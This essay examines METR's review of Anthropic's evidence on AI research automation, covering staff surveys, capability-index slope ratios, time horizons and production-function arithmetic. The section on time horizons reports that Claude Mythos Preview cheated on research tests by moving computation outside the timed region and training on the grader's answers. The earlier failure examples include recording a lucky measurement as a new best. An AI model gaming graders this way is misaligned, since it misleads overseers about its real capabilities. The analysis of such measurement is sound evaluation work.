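These grades reflect four significant issues and three minor ones. Two of the significant issues concern the survey. Its scale was coarse, and METR doubted that people can give calibrated answers about how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that they could judge how much a model they had barely used would improve with better scaffolding. METR classed the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues. The original version had one more significant issue, the miscounted answer, which lowered the grade for information, and one more minor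 issue, the missing "modest".

The other two significant issues would remain even if the survey were perfect. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for every dangerous field because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this likely but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in several fields. METR also pointed out that progress could speed up dramatically without full automation. AI systems could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the research direction, and the danger would be much the same. This is why METR marked itself "uncertain" on the second claim. The survey asked about replacing an entry-level researcher, so even 16 well-founded "no" answers would not have ruled out such a speed-up.

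METR concluded that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 supported this, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of internal use, capability-index results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningful but still needed the outside evidence.

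Much of that outside evidence appeared only after the release, so Anthropic could not have relied on it when deciding. METR graded no issue "critical" because it had other grounds for accepting the key conclusion. METR says that without them it would have asked for much more information, and called some of the issues critical if the reply had been inadequate. "Significant" therefore describes an issue's effect on what METR believed in the spring, and the argument Anthropic published in February was weaker than the word suggests.

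### What none out of 16 can establish

Suppose that a share *s* of comparable staff would say yes. If the 16 were a random sample, the chance of getting no yeses at all would be (1 − *s*)¹⁶. That chance falls to 5% when

*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

Even if every answer is a sincere no, the result is compatible at the 95% level with up to about 17% of comparable staff saying yes. Leaving out the person who never answered raises this bound to 18%. In the first answers, before any follow-up messages, 5 of the 16 (31%) said yes, which gives an upper bound of about 55% by the same method. The follow-ups changed the result much more than the missing answer did. The calculation also understates the uncertainty, because Anthropic chose the 16 for variety rather than at random.

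The 17% is a limit on the share of colleagues who hold an opinion. It is not the probability that the model has the capability, which depends on how reliably staff would notice and on whether they would all make the same mistake. Suppose the model could replace an entry-level researcher and each of the 16 had an even chance of recognising it. The chance that all of them would miss it is 1 in 65,536 if they judged independently, but 1 in 2 if they relied on the same experiences and conversations and so would all recognise it or all miss it. People who work in one company with one set of tools are somewhere between those extremes, and surveying 160 of them instead of 16 would not remove any blind spot they share.

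### Eighteen answers about Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic reported a similar survey of 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One respondent thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought the model had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying dialogue, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold one.

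Publishing the raw answers is better, and it lets readers compare models. If the one and the four are different people, 5 of 18 respondents (28%) gave Mythos Preview at least an even chance of replacing a junior colleague. The share for Opus 4.6, before the follow-ups, was 31%. Anthropic described the new model as a striking leap over the old one, yet this share did not rise. Perhaps the respondents had raised their idea of what a junior colleague does, or the two groups differed. The samples are also too small to reliably detect most changes. The share would have had to rise from about 30% to about 75% for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

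Anthropic correctly said the April results were "consistent with" the model falling short, but they were also consistent with many other conclusions. Anthropic based its determination mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that the model did not seem close to being able to replace researchers, especially senior ones. The officer formed this judgement by talking to employees and watching research get done. The company conceded that the basis for it was inherently hard to make clear to outsiders.

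Anthropic published three examples of the model's failures to convey the intuition. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model wrote, some of them after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model finished an optimisation task, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. A researcher would not normally do these things, and Anthropic says that several employees had been working on such problems for months. But staff found the examples by searching internal problem reports, with Claude's help, so they show how the model fails but not how often. An assistant can also fail in these ways every day and still speed up research a great deal.

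Anthropic also re-examined early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind. The company acknowledged that this introduced some selection bias, because it followed up only the positive claims and didn't look for contributions that staff had overlooked or understated.

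### Where the fourfold figure comes from

The best-known number from Anthropic's staff comes from a separate poll. The Mythos Preview system card reported a geometric mean productivity uplift "on the order of 4×", with a wide spread of answers. Productivity uplift is how many times more a worker produces with AI than without it. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published two months later, traces the figure to a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. For the method, the essay refers readers to the system card of a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi says in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the extended survey in that card was about Mythos.

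Sampling error is a much smaller concern with 130 respondents than with 16. But people may not be able to estimate the uplift at all, because each has to imagine a month of work without tools they now use every day. Anthropic expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower" than fourfold, since many respondents may not have thought about the subtleties of the question, but it gives no corrected figure.

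The result also can't be compared cleanly with February's, when the 16 staff estimated uplifts from Opus 4.6 of between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or twofold. The polls covered different people, so the higher figure doesn't show that the new model doubled the benefit within weeks. Anthropic had already noticed that its February figure was lower than those from earlier surveys aimed at "superusers". The choice of respondents can evidently change the estimate, perhaps by as much as a new model does. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold uplift would less than double the pace of overall progress.

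### Perceived speed, measured speed and value

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial comparing how fast developers thought they worked with AI with how fast they actually worked. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. In a later survey report, METR (2026) gave the gap as 40 percentage points and said it knew of no other study that had examined the same question with the same people through both a survey and a field experiment.

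The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than Mythos Preview, so the 19% slowdown has no bearing on Anthropic's staff today. Staff may still overestimate how much time AI saves them, but the size of the correction depends on whether the error is treated as a ratio or as a number of percentage points. In the trial, actual time was about one and a half times what developers thought it was. If Anthropic's respondents made the same proportional error, their fourfold uplift would be about 2.7. But a fourfold uplift means saving 75% of the time, and if respondents overestimated that saving by about 40 percentage points, as developers in the trial did, the real saving would be about 35% and the uplift only about 1.5. One trial of 16 people cannot show which correction is right, or whether either still applies.

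METR ran a second trial in late 2025, which suggested that AI sped developers up. But developers had become reluctant to do some tasks without AI and kept them out of the experiment, so METR did not consider the estimate reliable. This problem is likely to get worse, because it will be harder to get people to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

Surveys are cheaper, and between February and April 2026 METR ran one with 349 technical workers to see whether better questions would help. It distinguished speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) from value (how much more useful the work is to the person, their team or their leadership). The two differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose AI lets a researcher finish a normal 40-hour week's work in 20 hours, and she spends the other 20 building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 100 hours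 by hand. Everything she did would have taken 140 hours without AI, so her speed-up is 3.5 times, but if the dashboard adds little, her week's work might be only 1.1 times as valuable.

METR's respondents reported a median speed-up of threefold and a median gain in value of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question asked (there were three). METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking about the tasks they do now, including dashboards, which would inflate their estimates. The March poll may have reduced this inflation by specifying projects that people would have worked on regardless, but it would not exclude extra tasks within those projects.

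The value figures also have problems. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR paid roughly 70% of all participants. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but did not. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public results of the work in only two cases, and was confident that both people were overstating their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, but they may have over-corrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. If knowing about one experiment can lower people's estimates, then a developer's staff, who hear every day how capable the models are, may well give estimates that are too high.

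### Ratings made by Claude

Anthropic has also begun to measure automation without asking staff. In September 2026, it published an index of research automation, reporting that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

A model can rate far more work than a panel of employees could, and its ratings don't require anyone to imagine a month without AI. But a rise from 1% to 26% could come from a change in the work, in the rater, or in the records the rater reads. A reviewer would want to know whether the same version of Claude rated both months with the same instructions. If a newer version applies a looser standard for what counts as leading, rerunning it on the February records would expose the difference. It would also help to have people rate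 a random sample without seeing Claude's verdicts, along with extra cases near the boundary of "led", where a small shift in the standard would change the index most.

Anthropic has run one check of this kind on a different measure. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human's choice or the model's was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. To test whether the judge simply favoured AI suggestions, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the human had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge doesn't always prefer the model's choice, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias, because nobody knows how often an impartial judge would have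 preferred the models' choices in either set.

### Putting a survey to the test

Most of the faults METR found in the February survey are easy to fix, and a reviewer can test for several of them without access to the model.

The developer can measure the effect of framing by giving a random half of the staff a neutral questionnaire and the other half the original, then comparing the answers. With 130 respondents, this would reliably detect a shift from about 30% to about 54% in the share giving a particular answer. With 16, it would detect almost nothing, so a small survey has to rely on neutral wording. The questionnaire's title should not name the tier at stake, and its headings should not reveal what the company expects.

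METR recommends that the scale include an option such as "very unlikely" (below 1%), or that people be able to enter any percentage. Anthropic has written finer scales before. Its *Claude at Work Survey* divides productivity gains into steps of 20 percentage points and lets people answer that they get less done than before. A reviewer can check whether the lowest available answer covers probabilities both above and below the one at which the developer would act. If it does, the question cannot inform the decision.

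A stronger claim needs a larger sample. If no respondent says yes, it takes a random sample of 59 to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of staff would say yes, and 299 to show that fewer than 1% would. A large company could survey 59 people but perhaps not 299. The developer should also publish how it selected respondents, which version of the model they had used and for how long. METR also suggests asking managers, or staff who study productivity, since they may judge a team's output more soberly than its members do.

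Follow-up interviews should cover reassuring answers as well as alarming ones. Suppose 20 of 100 staff believe a model meets the threshold, but a tenth of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The raw count is then 26, made up of 18 people who believe the model meets the threshold and 8 who misread the question. Questioning only those who said yes removes the 8 and leaves 18, while questioning everyone also recovers the 2 who mistakenly said no, giving the correct 20. A one-sided follow-up can therefore be more accurate than none, which partly supports Anthropic's decision in February. But it can only lower the count. If the interviewer also talks five of the 18 out of their view, the count falls to 13, and outsiders cannot tell whether those five were persuaded or had misread the question. To limit this risk, the interviewer should not know the first answer, and the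 developer should publish the counts from before and after the interviews, with anyone who did not answer in a separate column.

Calibration takes longer to test, but Anthropic could begin with the February question, which was about what Opus 4.6 could become within three months. That period ended in May 2026, so Anthropic could check whether anyone had turned the model into a replacement for a junior researcher. It could then also have scored each person's original estimate if the form had allowed one.

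## Measuring whether capability is accelerating

The doubled-pace condition in Anthropic's policy depends on whether models are improving faster. Staff surveys and Claude's ratings don't show this, because they cover the work that goes into new models. Since April 2026 the company has tracked the pace with an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, and with a slope ratio, the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate. For Claude Mythos Preview the ratio was 1.86, 2.00 or 4.28, depending on where Anthropic split the trend.

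### From many benchmarks to one scale

A single benchmark can't show a trend over several years, because early models all score close to zero on it and later ones all score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one long scale. They adapted item response theory, a family of statistical models that lets examiners compare candidates who sat different papers. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

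score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to 1,324 real scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models and benchmarks link them.

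The scale has no natural zero or unit, so it has to be pinned to a reference. Adding the same number to every *C* and *D* leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every *α*. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic first pinned the scale to the wrong one of two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and corrected this with the release of Claude Opus 4.7. The mistake does not affect the slope ratio, because shifting the scale leaves both slopes unchanged and stretching it multiplies both by the same factor. However, points per year are not comparable across the two system cards.

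Anthropic took the method from Epoch AI's public implementation, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calls its own version the AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks appear in both Epoch AI's and Anthropic's data, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. This small overlap matters less for the slope ratio, which uses only Claude models.

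A reviewer should also ask whether doubling the slope is the same as doubling the pace, as the policy defines it. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is compute and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold effective scaleup, which adds *k* ln 9, or about 2.2*k*, to capability. Double that pace is an 81-fold scaleup, which adds about 4.4*k*, so under this relation the two definitions agree as long as *k* stays constant. The researchers' estimates of *k* from three families of Llama models ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. If *k* were higher for the newest models, the slope would steepen even if effective compute kept growing at the same rate.

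### Two slopes and three breakpoints

To calculate the ratio, Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and drops every model that did not set a new record. It plots the remaining scores against time, splits the series at a chosen model (the breakpoint), fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It did this using each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn as the breakpoint.

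The system card's text gives only the range of results, from 1.86 to 4.3. The legend of its chart lists the slopes, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, transcribes that legend in full. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, gives the same figures for the two Opus breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
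|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one can be below two, at two, or far above two, depending only on the choice of breakpoint. The earlier slopes differ by only 6%, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the later slopes, which are based on very few models. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later slope is based on just Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it depends on one gap in scores and one gap in dates. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview 61 days later. If it had announced the same model about ten weeks later than it did, the ratio would have been two.

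Even the size of the gap in scores is unclear. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, both read off the chart. A gain of eight points in 61 days is 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. A slope of 67.4 points a year would imply a gain of 11 points over the same period. The newsletter suggests that the chart was misread, but Anthropic may also have used different dates. A table of scores and dates would resolve the discrepancy.

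Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the best-fitting breakpoint, so the analyst doesn't choose it. They also tested the method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it gave a false positive in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. At the average rate, a positive result can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 20% probability of acceleration to 40% at most. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Anthropic's procedure differs in several ways and could have a higher or lower false-positive rate, but it uses data from far fewer models.

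Two straight lines also can't represent a one-off jump. Suppose a company improves by a steady 15 points a year, and one model gains 6 extra points because it is much larger than its predecessors. If that model appears 61 days after the breakpoint, the later slope is 51 points a year and the ratio is 3.4. If the next record comes a year after the breakpoint and reflects only the steady improvement plus the same 6 points, the average pace since the breakpoint is 21 points a year and the ratio is 1.4. The underlying rate stayed at 15 points a year throughout, so a high ratio right after a big release is weak evidence of a lasting change. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

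### What the checks covered

Anthropic recalculated the ratio after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models (ablation). It refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, to produce error bars. In a walk-forward test, it refitted the index as of each past release date to see whether every new Claude model looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

In its section on the index, the company reports that the ablations confirmed "the relative stability of the slope ratio", but in its conclusion it writes that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes we made to stress-test it". Both statements could be true if the ratio always stays above one, but the ratio's size also matters because the threshold is two.

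The walk-forward test is the most useful of these checks because it could show how often the method gives false alarms on Anthropic's own data. The system card explains the test's purpose but doesn't report how many earlier models looked like trend breaks. The record-setting series up to Opus 4.6 has eight models, and a slope ratio needs at least three, so only six tests are possible. Six tests without a false alarm would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a false alarm rate as high as 39%, even assuming the tests are independent.

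The error bars show how much the score depends on which of Anthropic's usual benchmarks go into the index. They don't cover the effect of adding benchmarks from outside that collection. Even so, Anthropic calls the error bars for Mythos Preview "quite large". For comparison, Epoch AI's public score for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, is 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. A three-point error at one end of a 61-day segment changes its slope by 18 points a year, which is more than the old slope itself.

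The bars are wide because most benchmarks in the collection are now too easy. Under the formula above, the capability gap between scores of 95% and 97% is more than six times the gap between 50% and 52%, so a few mislabelled questions can greatly change a top model's estimated capability. At the other extreme, Ho and colleagues note that the method tends to overestimate the difficulty of very hard benchmarks because few models have scored well on them yet.

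Anthropic is most uncertain about the selection of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The company used the benchmarks it regularly tracks and admits that this has a selection effect. Using a standing list makes it harder to choose tests after seeing the results. But a company tends to track what it wants to improve, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores.

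The weights are also partly arbitrary. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. They also cite a colleague's analysis in which scores varied along two main dimensions, general capability and "Claudiness", his name for strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well AI can construct exploits, and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in that skill. An index with many such tests would probably show a bigger jump than one with many vision tests.

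Anthropic changed its selection of evaluations in May. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by the same consultant, reports that Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's score from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. The older models' scores all changed slightly, which suggests that Anthropic had recalculated them on the smaller set. The consultant had used the earlier scores to predict a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. The new scores lowered that prediction to 33.8 hours.

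### What caused the bend

A ratio above two would not have met the threshold by itself, because the threshold counts only acceleration that comes from automating AI research, while the index measures progress from every cause. The industry's pace had already nearly doubled without AI-automated research being needed to explain it. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units a year, a ratio of 1.95. They think reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably explain why progress after September 2024 ran ahead of the earlier trend.

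Anthropic therefore uses the slope ratio to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if total progress has not sped up, AI can't have sped it up much. This reasoning fails when AI only prevents a slowdown, a case that the July revision of the policy excluded.

How much the cause of the speedup matters depends on the breakpoint. To double the earlier pace by itself, AI would have to add as many points a year as the earlier slope. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, that is 15.7 of the 51.7 extra points a year, so AI would need to account for only 30% of the speedup. At Sonnet 4.5, it would need to account for all of it. At Opus 4.5, even all of it would be too little, because the speedup is 13.3 points a year and doubling takes 15.5. The conclusion therefore depends on attributing the speedup to other causes at Opus 4.6, where Anthropic has the fewest models, but that attribution makes little difference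 at Opus 4.5.

Anthropic gave what it called four independent reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, held to "confirm" that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic concedes that it is least able to substantiate this evidence publicly, because the details are sensitive. External reviewers received more of the details, but the review that METR published in May covers the argument about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not assess the interviews about Mythos Preview.

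A reviewer with access to the interview notes would want to know how much of the bend the identified advances explain. If they account for 5 of 8 extra points, the other 3 are still unexplained. The reviewer would also need to ask when the advances would have come without AI. This is a different question from who had the idea, since a researcher may have an idea unaided and still test it weeks earlier because Claude wrote the experiment. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the lines of code its engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, climbed in 2025 once Claude could run code, and rose more steeply in 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but these figures make it harder to assume that AI's help was negligible.

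Anthropic next argues that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. Even if AI caused the bend, then, the ratio would not measure Mythos Preview's own contribution. This is correct, but it doesn't make a large contribution from Mythos Preview any less likely. If weaker models had already doubled the pace of research, Anthropic would have missed an earlier crossing of the threshold, and a stronger model would presumably help at least as much.

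Another of the company's reasons was that early claims of major research contributions by Mythos Preview all proved overstated on inspection. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be the model reliably carrying out an approach that a human had specified. In other cases, it became unclear who deserved credit once staff reconstructed the full timeline. These findings are evidence against the model working like an independent scientist. They are weaker evidence about speed, because a model that quickly and reliably carries out other people's ideas can accelerate research a good deal. The remaining reason, that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double overall progress, depends on a separate calculation.

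Only the interviews address what caused the bend. The other three reasons concern what Mythos Preview itself might do or could be shown to have done, so they can't make up for a mistake in the interviews. Calling the four reasons "independent" is therefore somewhat misleading, because they support two different conclusions and don't reinforce each other as they would if they all supported the same one.

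*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a rival explanation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expected that larger or better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, had driven the gain. He guessed that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The newsletter notes that this roughly matches the long-run trend in training compute, so larger pretraining explains the bend only if Anthropic's own models had been below that trend or had jumped above it. If Greenblatt's explanation is right, Anthropic was right about AI but gave human research too much credit. A reviewer could test the explanation with the training compute figures for each Claude model in the series, which only Anthropic has.

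### The measure after Mythos Preview

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, whose score was back on the earlier trend. The Opus 4.7 system card gives a slope of 13.6 points a year, on the corrected scale, for the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above that line, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that slope, Opus 4.7 was about a month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months ahead.

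The blogger thezvi took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the line because of its extra size. The result fits a one-off jump better than a faster trend across all of Anthropic's models. It is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because staff had used an early version for only about seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out, and much of the work on that model must have come before they had it.

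The slope ratio leaves out models that set no record, so Opus 4.7, which did not beat Mythos Preview, had no effect on it. Anthropic (2026) reported on 28 May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier either. Leaving out such models makes sense for tracking the best available capability, but it means that a jump raises the ratio at once, while months without a new record don't lower it until the next record arrives. By the figures in the Opus 4.7 card, Mythos Preview was 8.1 points above the trend line's value on the day of Opus 4.6's release. That gain is 3.6 times the old pace if measured over 61 days, but 1.9 times if measured up to 28 May. Anthropic could fix this by also publishing the ratio calculated to the present day, counting the time since the last record.

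Anthropic released its next new model in June in two configurations: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a few trusted partners. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The August risk report disclosed a stronger internal model, Model 2. thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts Model 2 only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or a little over a month of progress at the old rate.

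However, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it many general skills. If so, an index of general capability may miss the models that matter most for automated research. A company could double the pace of its research with a specialised model that never sets a record on the index, and outsiders would see the effect only in later models.

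The August report expressed more concern about acceleration than the April system card did. A LessWrong post listed under *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, though by less than the policy's doubling. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its assessment than it was in earlier reports.

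By then Anthropic also believed its own models were a key reason the faster trend was continuing. The April interviews covered only the advances behind one model, so they can't show what caused later ones. Each new record needs its own investigation, and this gets harder as staff use AI for more of their work and have less experience of working without it.

### Time horizons and the scoring of cheating

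METR's time horizon measures the pace in a unit that is easier to picture. METR estimates how long each task in a collection takes skilled people, has an AI model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the results, on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a simple form of the curve, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are

odds = (*h*/*t*)^*β*

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how quickly success falls off. At *t* = *h* the odds are even. The 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

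Time horizons and the capability index usually give similar results. Ho and colleagues found that their scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports a fit above 99% with Anthropic's version. But any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will fit each other well. Testing for acceleration requires checking whether they also show the same departures from the trend. For Mythos Preview, the consultant predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours. METR had tested an early version and the prediction was for the one Anthropic launched, so the mismatch doesn't show that either measure is wrong. However, it means that time horizons don't provide outside confirmation of the April jump.

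Time horizons also raise the breakpoint problem in another form. Ho and colleagues compare their result with the study that introduced the measure, which identified a possible shortening of the doubling time from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. METR's January figures put the pace since 2024 at 2.2 times that of the whole series, but at only 1.5 times the pace since 2023. (The longer periods include the recent one, so these ratios understate the contrast between early and late.)

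In March 2026 METR corrected its estimates, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which hardly changes a trend measured over many years. It matters more for an acceleration threshold that depends on the latest few models, because it lowers the end of the series but not the beginning. At a doubling time of 89 days, a six-month segment contains about two doublings. If the correction takes the full 20% off the segment's last point and nothing off its first, the slope falls by 16%, and a slope ratio of 2.0 becomes 1.7. Over a one-year segment, the ratio would fall to 1.8.

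How cheating is scored makes a far larger difference. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. METR did not consider these figures robust.

Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic caught Mythos Preview cheating in two of its research tests. In a test of how much the model could speed up a training program, it moved the computation outside the part the grader timed. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's answers and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded runs with problems like these from the final scores.

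Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if the cheated runs count as failures, 57% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 70% if they count as successes. The corresponding odds of success are 0.67, 1.33 and 2.33. On the curve above, multiplying the odds by some factor at every task length multiplies the horizon by that factor to the power 1/*β*. The consultant's predictions for Mythos Preview, 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80%, imply a *β* of about 0.7. Compared with counting the cheated runs as failures, leaving them out would therefore multiply the horizon by 2.7, and counting them as successes would multiply it by six.

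The effect is especially large for strong models because few tasks are long enough to test them. The longest task in METR's collection takes 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. Estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far longer than any of these tasks, so both depend on extending the curve into a range with no data.

The three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon lead to incompatible conclusions about whether capability is accelerating. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If GPT-5.6 Sol came 140 days later, the best horizon did not grow on the lowest estimate, doubled every 55 days on the middle one, and doubled at least every 31 days on the highest. Because of the choice of scoring rule, the lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than 400 days of progress at METR's rate of 89 days per doubling.

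No rule is right for every purpose. Counting cheated runs as failures underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly. Leaving them out overestimates a model that cheated mainly on tasks it could not do. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can get past the grader, which matters for oversight but is a poor guide to research ability. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous capability should not use only the rule that gives the lowest result, since a model may fail the test by cheating and still have the capability. METR or a developer could narrow the range of estimates by closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks.

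## Converting staff productivity into the speed of research

Anthropic's case that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress depended partly on how it converted staff productivity into research speed. Staff who produce four times as much speed up AI progress by less than four times. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic combined the fourfold productivity uplift from its staff poll with its "best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output" and got a progress multiplier below two. It added that doubling the overall pace of progress through staff productivity would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold.

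The elasticity here is the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' output rises by one per cent. Anthropic did not publish the elasticity's value, the formula it belongs to, the multiplier, or the share of progress the company credits to larger training runs. Readers know only that an uplift of four gives a multiplier under two, and that an uplift of about 40 gives a multiplier of two.

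Anthropic based its determination mainly on daily use of the model, which is mostly evidence about the replacement condition in its policy. On the doubled-pace condition, the company argued that a model with narrow skills was unlikely to speed up progress that much, given how much talent and compute already go into improving models. The elasticity is the only number that connects the staff poll to the threshold, so it should be examined in more detail than one paragraph of a system card allows.

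### Why compute limits what extra labour can add

A production function is a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. In AI research, the main inputs are the researchers' work, *L*, and the compute they use for experiments, *E*. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, first small ones and then larger ones, so a team that has ideas four times as fast soon has to wait for chips to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

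The simplest production function is the Cobb-Douglas:

pace of research = *L*^*b* × *E*^(1 − *b*)

Doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of research. If labour quadruples and compute stays fixed, the pace is multiplied by 4^*b*, where *b* is the elasticity of the pace with respect to labour. If *b* is 0.5, the pace doubles. The value of *b* stays the same however large the uplift gets.

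A more general form, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), drops that last assumption:

pace of research = [*b* *L*^*ρ* + (1 − *b*) *E*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *σ* measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. As *σ* approaches 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and extra labour runs into a ceiling. Suppose a project takes ten days of human work and then ten days of waiting for an experiment. Staff who work four times as fast finish in 12.5 days instead of 20, which is 1.6 times as fast, and infinitely fast staff would still need ten days. (A CES function with *σ* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5 gives exactly these numbers.)

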